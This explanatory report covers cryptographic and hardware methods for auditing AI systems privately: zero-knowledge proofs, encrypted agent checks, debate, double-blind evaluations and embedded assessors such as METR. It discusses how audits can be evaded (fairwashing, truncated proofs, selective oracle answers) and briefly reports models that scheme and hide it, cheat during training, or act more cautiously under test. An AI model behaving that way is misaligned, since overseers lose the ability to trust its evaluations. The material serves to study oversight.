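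A company can serve the copy to its customers, accepting some loss of quality, or it can keep serving the original and sometimes fail to prove an answer it computed honestly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that these failures depend on the model's hidden calculations, so they leak information about those calculations. It proposes spot checks on the original model, with a small allowance for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee. At the default setting, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong on every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% would require 2,073 samples instead of 315 and 6.6 times as much work for the proof. The prototype took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

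Anchuri and colleagues give up more to gain more speed. In their protocol, the provider commits to every intermediate value in the calculation. The verifier picks one output value at random and checks that it follows from the committed weights and the values that feed into it. The verifier then picks one of those earlier values and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input. This evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes to produce, but it is moderately larger than zkLLM's proofs and reveals some of the weights.

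The protocol is good at catching a provider that runs a different model, because two models that behave differently also differ in many of their internal values. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, three kinds of forgery failed across millions of random paths. But the protocol does not guarantee that a provider's answer is correct. A cheat who alters one value in a layer of N values has at most a 1/N chance of getting caught on each path. In a hypothetical layer of 10,000 values, checking 1,000 random paths would catch the cheat only about 10% of the time. That detection rate could be acceptable to an auditor who sends many test questions and can impose a heavy fine, but not to someone who needs to rely on one particular answer.

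| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| Protocol of Anchuri and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Milliseconds | Moderately larger | – | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion weights), 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | – | Yes |

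### Audits of private models and training data

Regulators may care more about the whole model or its training data than about individual answers. In 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues presented ZkAudit, in which a company publishes fingerprints of its weights and training data and proves that it trained the model on that data. An outsider can then ask, for example, whether the data includes a particular copyrighted picture, and the company returns the answer with a proof that it calculated the answer correctly. ZkAudit worked for image classifiers and simple recommendation systems.

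Proving how a company trained a model takes a lot of computation. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) describes proofs for logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, on 4 gigabytes of data. Producing the proof took about 4,000 times as much work as the training, and the proof was up to a tenth of the size of the data.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by proving only how the finished model performs. The auditor first chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable. The company then commits to its weights before the auditor reveals the test questions, because a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Finally, the company proves the model's score without revealing the weights. An auditor could use this method to measure how reliably a model refuses dangerous requests, though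 the company would already know those questions at the next audit.

For test sequences of 512 tokens, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second. These times cover only the main parts of the calculation, which Liang and colleagues measured separately, so a complete audit would take longer.

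### Can anyone prove a frontier training run?

A leading developer's training run repeats calculations like these an enormous number of times and adjusts the weights after each step. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a whole run would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that this figure reflects the methods tried so far and not a fundamental limit. It estimates that its own design would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run.

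Before training, the company publishes a fingerprint of its model design, dataset and starting weights. At every step, its chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer. The auditor's device separately hashes the traffic between machines. Once the company can no longer change these records, the auditor picks steps to check. For each one, the company reloads the stored weights, repeats the step, and proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match the hashes. It could also prove claims about the run so far, such as that its total computation is still below a legal threshold.

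The comparison with 500,000 overstates the improvement. Proving every calculation would take 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself, while the 2% to 10% covers only the company's overhead during training and leaves out the work of producing the proofs. Most of the saving comes from checking less. At the old rate, proving ten steps out of a million would take five times as much computation as the whole run, so the design also has to check only a sample of the calculations within each step.

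Checking less means missing some cheating. If a company falsifies a share s of its steps and the auditor checks n of them at random and in full, the chance of catching at least one false step is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If 1% of the steps are false, 300 checks catch the company 95% of the time. If only one step in a million is false, they catch it about 0.03% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues invoke the PCP theorem from computer science, under which a verifier can confirm a long proof by reading a few random parts of it, provided the proof is written in a form that spreads any error across many places. An ordinary training record lacks this property, because a company can insert one false step and then train honestly from the altered weights.

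This matters little for a cap on computing power, since a few false steps barely change the total. It could matter a great deal for a ban on certain training data, though, because a small amount may be enough to teach a model something dangerous.

The design also relies on more than mathematics. A company could invent a consistent set of records for a run that never happened, so the auditor needs a device on the network. That device can't monitor traffic inside a single machine, and matching the traffic it does monitor to the company's calculations is the central unsolved engineering problem. The chips must also give exactly the same result each time. The team measured an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2% from this requirement on a model with 7 billion weights, but one common way of splitting a model across chips would lose 64% to 89% of its communication speed until somebody writes better software.

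The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres, which together make up much of what leading developers now do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working demonstration to take about three years and list 13 open problems. They make a good case that the estimate of 500,000 is no reason to give up on such proofs. But nobody has measured the system at frontier scale, so their title's claim that the proofs are "possible" there is still a prediction.

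### Audits on encrypted data

A company may want an outside specialist to check its AI agents without seeing its confidential information. Suppose an agent may read internal price lists but must send customers only the public version. To judge whether an email breaks this rule, the specialist needs the agent's instructions, the recipient, the email text and the source of that text, all of which are confidential.

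*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this called SealCall. Before the agent uses a tool, software on the customer's side turns the task, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers and encrypts it. The specialist's server uses homomorphic encryption to compare this list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions, then returns encrypted similarity scores. The customer's software decrypts the scores and blocks the action if the highest one is above a threshold.

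On 1,252 proposed actions from public tests, of which 535 were unsafe, SealCall had a mean F1 score of 0.840. F1 combines two kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of unsafe actions caught, FP the number of safe actions blocked and FN the number of unsafe actions missed. A perfect system scores 1, but one that blocked everything would still score 0.60 on these cases. SealCall wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe actions, or about 80. Together with the F1 score, this implies that it caught roughly 446 unsafe actions and missed 89.

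Unsafe actions are much rarer in normal use. If one action in 1,000 were unsafe (a hypothetical rate), SealCall would block about 135 safe actions for each unsafe one it caught.

The encrypted comparison took 0.176 seconds, over 9,000 times as long as the same comparison on readable data. Including preparation, a check took about 0.66 seconds plus any network delay, which is probably an acceptable wait before an agent sends an email. In a separate test, all 760 encrypted decisions matched the unencrypted ones.

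SealCall's weakness is its scoring method. Logistic regression, a standard and much simpler method, scored 0.913 on the same cases, blocked fewer safe actions and ran faster under encryption. Luo and colleagues also built 80 scenarios in which the proposed action stayed the same but the user's permission changed. Neither SealCall nor the alternatives got every decision right in any scenario. Such a check is mainly meant to decide whether an agent has permission, and this version can't be relied on to do that.

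The customer has to trust its own software, which prepares the data, holds the key and makes the final decision. It must also trust the specialist to do the calculation honestly, because encryption hides the data but doesn't prove that the result is correct. A dishonest specialist could return a false score that makes a dangerous action look safe. Adding a cryptographic proof of the calculation could prevent this, but would require more computation. SealCall also doesn't protect an AI provider from a malicious customer, because the customer controls the software that decides whether to block an action.

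### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can be correct even if its inputs are fake. A company could prove that a classifier labelled every conversation in its log "harmless" even if it had invented those conversations or left out the worst ones. Users' devices could sign each message before sending it, which would make conversations harder to fake, but somebody would still have to check that the log was complete. Results from outside tools, such as a web search, raise the same problem, and Song explicitly excludes their truth from what FlashProve-Next guarantees.

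A company might also use the certified model only when someone is checking. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and serves customers a biased one. One aim Policharla describes is to prove that every answer to every client came from the certified model. That requires proofs for every answer, or for a random sample from a complete list of answers, and everyone must check against the same published fingerprint. Otherwise, a regulator with 1,000 valid proofs can't tell whether the millions of answers without proofs came from the certified model.

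Even for a single answer, the proof may cover less than a customer assumes. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the most likely continuation of a passage. An optional setting checks every token, but by a looser standard. According to Solberg, if the provider cuts a reply short, the shortened version still passes. A provider could therefore remove a safety warning from the end of an answer and still produce a valid proof.

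Finally, the rule itself may not make anyone safer. A company could prove that it ran Llama Guard 3 on every reply, but that filter missed nearly half of the unsafe material in the tests of hardware-signed filters. A model could refuse all the auditor's dangerous requests but answer the same requests when they are worded differently. A company could also prove that its training run stayed below a legal limit on computing power, even though a more efficient method gave the model the abilities the limit was meant to prevent.

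## Which checks cannot be made private?

Cryptographic proofs work when a computer can check the rule by calculation. Some checks also need a person's judgment or a laboratory measurement. In October 2026 Chiesa and colleagues proved that no general method can make all checks of this kind private, even if the prover and the verifier spend far longer on the proof than the check takes. These checks can be private if the person or laboratory signs each answer, but the signer then has to see the private data.

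### Doctors, laboratories and oracles

For example, an employer may need to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights. There is no formula for this, so a physician has to read the worker's medical records.

In the second example, an AI system designs a drug molecule, and a possible business partner wants evidence that the drug works before paying for it. Only a laboratory test can provide that evidence, and the test needs a sample. Anyone who has the sample can analyse it to work out the molecule's structure, which is the trade secret.

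Chiesa and colleagues treat the physician and the laboratory test as oracles. In computer science, an oracle is a function f that answers questions but whose inner workings nobody can see. A private database or the web can also be an oracle. The statement to prove changes from D(x, w) = 1 to

D^f(x, w) = 1,

where w is still the secret and x the public conclusion, and the raised f means that the checking program D may put questions to the oracle.

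An ordinary zero-knowledge proof fails when a check depends on a physician's judgment, because the prover has to turn every step of the check into arithmetic, and nobody can do that for the judgment. The prover could report the physician's answers, but it could also invent them. If the verifier asks the physician directly, it has to know the question, which may contain the secret.

### A table of random bits

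The proof models this difficulty as a puzzle about a table with 2^m rows and m columns. Every entry is a random 0 or 1, and every row has its own label. Anyone can ask the oracle for an entry by naming its row and column. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and the prover's secret is that row's label. In the drug example, each row is a molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means the molecule passed that test.

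A particular row is all zeros with probability 1/2^m. The chance that the table has no such row is therefore

(1 − 1/2^m)^(2^m),

which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as m grows. In a table with m = 3, it is about 34%. Here is one with no row of zeros, next to a version that a cheat has altered:

| Row label | Real table | Cheat's table |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 001 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
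| 010 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 011 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 |
| 100 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 101 | 1 1 1 | **0 0 0** |
| 110 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 111 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |

A verifier could read all of this table, but could not read all of a table with m = 100. Even after testing a trillion rows of the larger table, the verifier would have less than a one in a quintillion chance of having found a row of zeros.

Suppose there is a private way to prove the claim. A cheating prover picks a row at random, say row 101, and runs the honest prover's program, but answers "zero" whenever the program queries the oracle about that row. The program then sends exactly the messages an honest prover would send if the real table had a zero in that row.

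The verifier has to reject these messages if the left-hand table is real and accept them if the right-hand one is. The tables differ only in row 101, so a verifier that never asks about that row receives the same information in both cases and makes the same decision. To decide correctly, it has to ask about row 101. But when the prover is honest, 101 is the secret the method was supposed to hide, so the verifier has learned the secret.

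Mixing the true row with a thousand decoys wouldn't help, because anyone with the verifier's list of questions could test each row against it and keep the one that was all zeros.

Chiesa and colleagues express the conflict as

α + β + ε ≥ (1 − 1/2^m)^(2^m) > 0.36,

where α is the chance that an honest prover fails to convince the verifier, β is the chance that a cheat succeeds, and ε is the chance that someone with the verifier's records can recover a valid secret. If α and β are both 1%, ε is at least 34%. That figure covers all random tables, and only about 37% of them have exactly one row of zeros. When there is exactly one secret to protect, the verifier therefore learns it more than nine times out of ten.

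The result rules out both zero knowledge and a much weaker kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn a lot about the secret but can't recover all of it.

*Must you know the code of f to securely compute f?* (Rosulek, 2012) had already used the same central idea to prove a similar result for one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. If two parties can submit inputs to such a function and see the outputs but can't use its code, one can't privately prove to the other that it knows an input that produces a given output. As in the table argument, the proof changes the function at one secret point and shows that the verifier has to query it there.

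### Why a second AI doesn't help

In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, who may be a person. Researchers hope to use debate to check AI work that is too long or difficult for people to check unaided. The judge needs to consult the oracle far less often than the full check would require. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that this depends on one of the two systems being truthful.

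Debate reduces the work of checking a claim but doesn't make the check private. If both systems know the secret, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the system making the claim knows it, the judge and the opposing system could cooperate to uncover it. A single verifier could also run the opponent's and judge's programs itself, so a private debate would give that verifier a private check with only one prover, which the table argument rules out. This reasoning assumes that the honest opponent's program is efficient enough to run, so it doesn't cover debates that need an opponent with unlimited computing power.

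Chen, Kalai and Xi do not use the second AI when a check is "robust", meaning that its result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose a check asks human experts 10,000 questions about a company's records and tolerates up to 5% wrong answers. To get a false result accepted, a cheat would have to falsify more than 500 answers. A verifier who asked the experts 90 randomly chosen questions again would have a 99% chance of finding at least one falsified answer.

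Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) reduce the work further in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* by returning the AI to a saved state between questions, so that it can't adjust one answer to fit another. In an experiment with an image classifier as the oracle, the verifier typically needed about 76 questions, even for a calculation that used the oracle 67 million times. With so few questions, it could be affordable to have human experts check which laws a company has broken. But each question the verifier repeats may reveal part of the company's records.

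### Signed answers

Privacy becomes possible if the oracle signs its answers. When the prover asks question q, the oracle returns

(a, σ),

where a is the answer and σ is a digital signature covering both the question and the answer. Anyone with the oracle's public key can check the signature without asking the question again.

In the employment example, the worker's side puts the medical questions to the physician and collects the signed answers. Sending these to the employer would reveal the records, so the worker's side instead gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a set of records and signed answers, that every signature is valid, and that the checking program accepts them. Checking these conditions is an ordinary calculation because the physician has already answered the questions. The employer needs only the proof and the physician's public key.

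The cheat with the altered table now fails because the oracle never signed the zeros it relies on. Chiesa and colleagues prove that the method works for every check that consults an oracle, provided that collision-resistant hash functions exist, meaning functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The proof the method produces is also quick to verify.

Relying on few assumptions is useful as AI puts cryptographic assumptions under more scrutiny. Guan and colleagues cite AI results, still under review, that would refute a well-known conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. If the results are right, there is also a faster way to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which many common digital signatures rely on. That attack wouldn't apply to the signatures in this method, because they can be built from hash functions alone.

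### What the signer can see and do

The physician still reads the records, and the laboratory still receives the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues state that the signer sees the questions, and that everybody has to trust it to sign only genuine answers, keep its key safe and keep the questions private. When the oracle is a database or an AI model, a trusted execution environment (TEE) could do the signing, though such hardware has its own weaknesses.

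A signature also doesn't show that the answer is right. The theorem treats an oracle as a fixed function that always answers a question the same way, but a physician may judge a borderline case differently from one day to the next. A company could ask one physician repeatedly, or ask several, and build its proof on the one favourable answer. Because the proof hides the questions, the verifier wouldn't see the unfavourable answers. As one remedy, the signer could number its answers for each case, and the checking program could require the full series. The employer would also have to choose or approve the physicians, since a worker could otherwise find one who signs anything.

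### Judging whether a conversation is harmful

Deciding whether a conversation is dangerous often takes judgment. Two careful readers may disagree about whether a question about a poison comes from a novelist or from someone planning a murder. A provider that wants to prove something about such conversations without showing them to a regulator needs a substitute for the regulator's own reading.

One option is a fixed classifier. Because it is a program, the provider can prove what it decided, but the proof covers only that verdict. Rosulek notes that a function poses no obstacle if anyone can learn its rule by querying it enough times, since the parties can then use the rule itself. A classifier trained on experts' past decisions is an imperfect attempt to learn the experts' rule. The more closely it matches the experts, the fewer conversations anyone needs to read, but the unusual conversations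 it gets wrong are the ones where a human reader would be most useful.

The other option is to have a trusted person read a sample. Suppose a provider claims that at most 2% of the conversations it blocked last month were harmless. It commits to the full list, and the regulator then picks 1,000 at random. An independent reader examines them without the users' names and signs a verdict on each. The provider proves that no more than 20 of the signed verdicts are "harmless", and the regulator learns nothing else. This is much less intrusive than giving the regulator the archive, but a stranger still reads 1,000 users' conversations.

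An AI model could be the reader. *Agentic Witnessing* tests this idea on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as private. The AI auditor that reads the code can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". It answers at most 40 questions per session, so its answers can reveal at most 80 bits. A second AI system chooses the questions and combines the answers into a verdict.

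The system was good at checking whether the code matched the paper, and it answered "no" every time it was given a randomly chosen wrong paper. It was less consistent on three more subjective questions, such as whether the code was of production quality. Although the code was the same in both runs, 18 of the 63 verdicts on these questions (about 29%) changed. The paper reporting this test gives the share as less than 20%, which is true only if all five questions are counted. Whether a conversation is harmful is at least as subjective as whether code is well written, so a signed verdict from a system like this could depend partly on chance. The test also only simulated the secure hardware, so it provides no evidence about how well the hardware would protect the data.

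### Private checks that remain possible

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every oracle, including one whose answers are random, but it doesn't show that any particular safety rule is impossible to check privately. A limit on the total computation used in training needs no oracle, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues can propose a mathematical proof of compliance with it. A duty to maintain "meaningful" human oversight needs one, because somebody has to decide what counts as meaningful. Lawmakers who want private checks therefore have a reason to prefer rules that a program can apply, although such rules may be easier to satisfy without making anyone safer.

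Real oracles also have patterns that random tables lack, and a prover can sometimes use them. In Rosulek's example, which is based on blind signatures, a client disguises a message, has it signed, and then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on a message the signer never saw. This depends on the mathematics of the signature, and a physician can't judge a medical record scrambled in the same way.

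Even a physical measurement can sometimes be private. Arms inspectors want to confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning its design. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated a technique that uses neutrons to confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. In such schemes, the owner secretly loads the detectors with the negative of the picture a genuine warhead would produce. If the inspected object is genuine, the picture and its negative add up to a uniform image. The inspector chooses at random which detectors to use on which object, so the owner can't prepare a special negative for a fake.

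This works because the rule requires only that two objects match. Someone still has to establish that the reference warhead is genuine, and *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* notes that decades of research have not yet produced a fully worked-out optimal protocol.

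## Can outsiders test a model while both sides keep their secrets?

When an outside evaluator tests an AI model, both sides have secrets to protect, unlike in a warhead inspection, where only the owner does. The developer wants to hide the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator wants to hide the test questions. In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners announced the first test of a company's secret model in which hardware protected both sides' secrets. That method suits only some kinds of test. For the rest, AI companies have started to let a few trusted outsiders into their offices.

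### Why the questions have to stay secret

A model that has seen a safety test during training can score well on it without being safe. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) cite a study of 31 models that, by their account, found strong evidence that about half had been trained on leaked test questions. Another study they cite found that leaks raise scores, and more so for larger models.

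Test questions can end up in a model's training data without anyone cheating. An evaluator who sends questions through a developer's ordinary service hands them over in readable form, and the developer may later train on logs that contain them. The developer can promise to keep no logs, but the evaluator can't check that it kept the promise.

The evaluator could avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines, as anyone can with an open-weight model. But the weights of a leading model are very valuable to a thief or a competitor. As far as Trask and colleagues know, no developer has ever given an outside evaluator a readable copy of such weights just to keep a test secret.

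### Two rehearsals

OpenMined, a nonprofit, has worked on this problem for years through PySyft, its free software for analysing data that belongs to someone else. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two early trials. In one, in 2023, the French video site Dailymotion loaded data about its recommendations onto a secure server and gave outside researchers invented data to practise on. The researchers wrote a program to test whether the site favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion read the program and ran it on the real data, and the researchers received only the answer, which was that the site did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

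In 2024 Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tried something closer to a secret test. Anthropic supplied a model, the institute supplied biology questions, and a trusted execution environment (TEE) ran the model on the questions. Both were stand-ins that anyone could download: the model was GPT-2, from 2019, and the questions were five rows of a public dataset. Anthropic could also read the institute's evaluation code. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that this trial did not reach the main goal of getting two organisations to risk their real secrets.

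### The double-blind pilot

The 2026 pilot used real secrets. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model released in 2025. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes independent audits, was the evaluator. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry group MLCommons, and from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The TEE combined an Intel processor with one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip in Google's cloud.

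Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator gathers its questions and its own code.
2. One side starts the TEE and pays for it. That side can switch the TEE off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the TEE for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If the two programs have to fit together closely, each side can upload a dummy model or dummy questions for the other to practise on.
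5. Both sides upload their real material and their code, with the secret passages of the code blacked out.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. Once it has both approvals, the TEE runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed on in advance.

In the sixth step, each side has to approve code it can't fully read. OpenMined handles this with a program that checks the blacked-out passages and allows them to use only operations from an approved list. The list includes adding two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection. This can work because a model's code consists mostly of ordinary operations from public libraries, and the trade secret is how the developer combines them. The evaluator then knows that the hidden passages can't send its questions anywhere, but not what they do to the answers. Hidden code could, for example, use only permitted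 arithmetic to make the model more cautious in the test than it is with customers.

AVERI decrypted the model's responses, and its staff graded them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with some small-scale figures, and nobody published a safety score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also tested the same model with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations will trust the method with real secrets, but the public learned nothing about how safe the model is.

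None of the partners has published a price. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at under 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 tests of its own chips, not from the pilot. They say the main cost is the labor of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. AVERI took no payment for its role. It refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

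### What each side still had to trust

Google did not rewrite all its code using public libraries, because that would have been too much work for a pilot. AVERI went ahead knowing that it could not inspect some of the code or confirm that it used only approved operations. This left the guarantee against leaks incomplete where Google had the most control.

AVERI also relied on Google for evidence about the TEE. Google's services signed and verified the hardware report. Google publishes the source code of the operating system inside the TEE, but outsiders can't rebuild the exact version that ran, because each build needs a private signing key.

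Trask and colleagues argue that a TEE protects the data inside it unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against the user. In the pilot, the cloud company was also the developer, so AVERI was hiding its questions from Google inside Google's own data centre. Google could have attempted a physical attack such as TEE.fail without the chip maker's help, but it had little reason to do so for a few safety questions about an old model. It would have more reason to attack a secret government test of whether a model can help build a nerve agent. Moving the test to another company's cloud would protect the evaluator better, but Google would then have to send its weights to a competitor.

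Google took less risk because the weights stayed on its own premises, though it still had to trust the chip makers and OpenMined's software to keep AVERI from copying them.

### Tests that fit and tests that don't

The method works best with a fixed list of questions and a scoring rule that both sides agree on beforehand. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* describes one such test, AILuminate, which sends a set of prompts, records the responses, and uses other AI models to decide which responses break the rules. That scoring could also run inside the TEE, so that only a total came out. The model must also fit inside the TEE. Flash-Lite ran on one graphics chip, but the largest models would need many connected TEEs, which Trask and colleagues name as their next step.

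Open-ended testing is harder to fit into the double-blind design. A tester who gets a strange answer wants to follow it up, perhaps with a new program that both sides would have to approve. Tests of AI agents often need a web browser or other outside tools, but the design depends on blocking network access from inside. OpenAI says it sets up independent testing so that outside teams can apply their own methods. For GPT-5, these tests covered deception, planning laboratory work, and long tasks done without supervision.

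Research on a model's internals conflicts with the method more directly. An evaluator who wants to read or alter the model's intermediate calculations needs access to part of what the TEE is meant to hide. Both sides could approve a program that performs one such measurement and releases only the result, but exploratory research usually requires more than one.

A test of the finished model can also come too late. MINT Research describes a proposal by the evaluator Apollo Research to have outsiders examine training runs. Apollo expects some models to start scheming partway through training and then learn to hide it, so tests of the final model would miss it. In the least intrusive form of the proposal, evaluators would test copies saved during training, which could be done with a fixed set of secret questions. The more intrusive forms cover the training data and how the developer responded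 to warning signs. For these, someone has to read records and question staff, which a list of approved operations can't cover.

### Letting trusted people in

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a six-member team from METR, which works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety decisions, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see that material and publish reasoned conclusions instead. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

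OpenAI followed in November with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each assessor works within a scope it has agreed with the company.

| | Double-blind pilot | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Responses to their own questions | Internal tools and systems, almost as much as the company's risk team | Whatever falls within each agreed scope |
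| Redaction | The evaluator's report to Google is confidential | Anthropic can redact non-public information; METR can say that it did, and whether findings depended on it | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Method published, but no score | No veto for Anthropic | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for delays |

An agreed scope can exclude the most important question. The terms of the outside investigation into the Hugging Face break-in ruled out studying how the agents' behaviour had arisen during training. Outsiders had no chance to check the claim in OpenAI's own account, published the same day, that complex cheating had become more common during a training run and that further training had then reinforced it.

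METR's broader access at Anthropic should help with questions like that, but it has also drawn criticism. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised the arrangement in September, he compared it to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) counters in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would have to step aside.

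METR's record suggests that it doesn't simply go along with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) publicly found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in its February risk report. The point about authority is harder to answer, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank can't make its supervisors leave. The government evaluators proposed in the draft SAFE AI Act would be closer to bank supervisors.

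### What METR's readers have to trust

The first major assessment under the new arrangement came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

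METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would help any competitor. But readers can't repeat METR's reasoning, and they might disagree with it if they could. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them.

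Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on evidence they will probably never see. They depend less on Anthropic's good faith, because METR lists the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If Anthropic had hidden something only because it was embarrassing, METR could at least have said that a finding rested on redacted material.

The arrangement has already given the public information it would otherwise have lacked. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but "about two"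 would have told readers more. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A double-blind test couldn't have found any of this, because the evidence was in company records, not in a model's answers.

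An advantage of fixed tests is that others can repeat them. A second evaluator could run the same secret questions on the same model and compare the results, whereas a second team inside Anthropic would have to redo months of reading and interviews. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

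Demand for both kinds of check is likely to grow. From January 2028, Illinois will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits every year and publish summaries. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has suggested letting companies pay for such audits but not choose the auditor.

### Whose conversations do the testers read?

Neither route relies much on the public's conversations with a model. In the double-blind pilot, people paid or assigned to write test prompts wrote every question, and a model running in isolation produced every response. METR's study of research speed was about Anthropic's own staff and models. Access like that of Anthropic's risk team doesn't have to include customers' conversations, which Anthropic lets only a few approved reviewers see.

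Some assessments do involve users' conversations. To check what a safety classifier misses, an assessor needs real traffic or a very good imitation of it, and one who examines training data may find users' conversations there if the company trains on them. For some of these assessments, Beers and Toner suggest the arrangement that Dailymotion used. Researchers could write a program to measure, for example, how often a chatbot gives toxic answers, and the company could run it on its logs and return only the result. As with Anthropic's usage studies, the company would still have to store the conversations. It could also refuse to run the program, as Dailymotion could have done.

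## Can governments check data centres without reading what runs in them?

An outside evaluator can test only the models that a company hands over. If two rival governments agreed to limit AI training, each would also want evidence that the other was not secretly training other models. Inspectors could probably check a large data centre's declared work without reading it, using equipment that might take a few years to finish developing. Showing that a data centre does no undeclared work is much harder, and small hidden sites may escape notice.

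### Why governments would start with the chips

Developing AI takes data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy, while computing power comes from machines that take up space and use a lot of electricity. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) that the chips supplying this power are therefore easier to control than data or algorithms.

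Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and few firms can make them. NVIDIA designs most of those sold outside China, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of NVIDIA's. Governments can therefore count many chips before they reach a data centre.

An inspector who knows how many chips a data centre has can also calculate the most computation it could do, without knowing what it runs. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second can perform at most about 3.2 × 10²² in a year, and multiplying that by the number of chips gives the data centre's yearly maximum.

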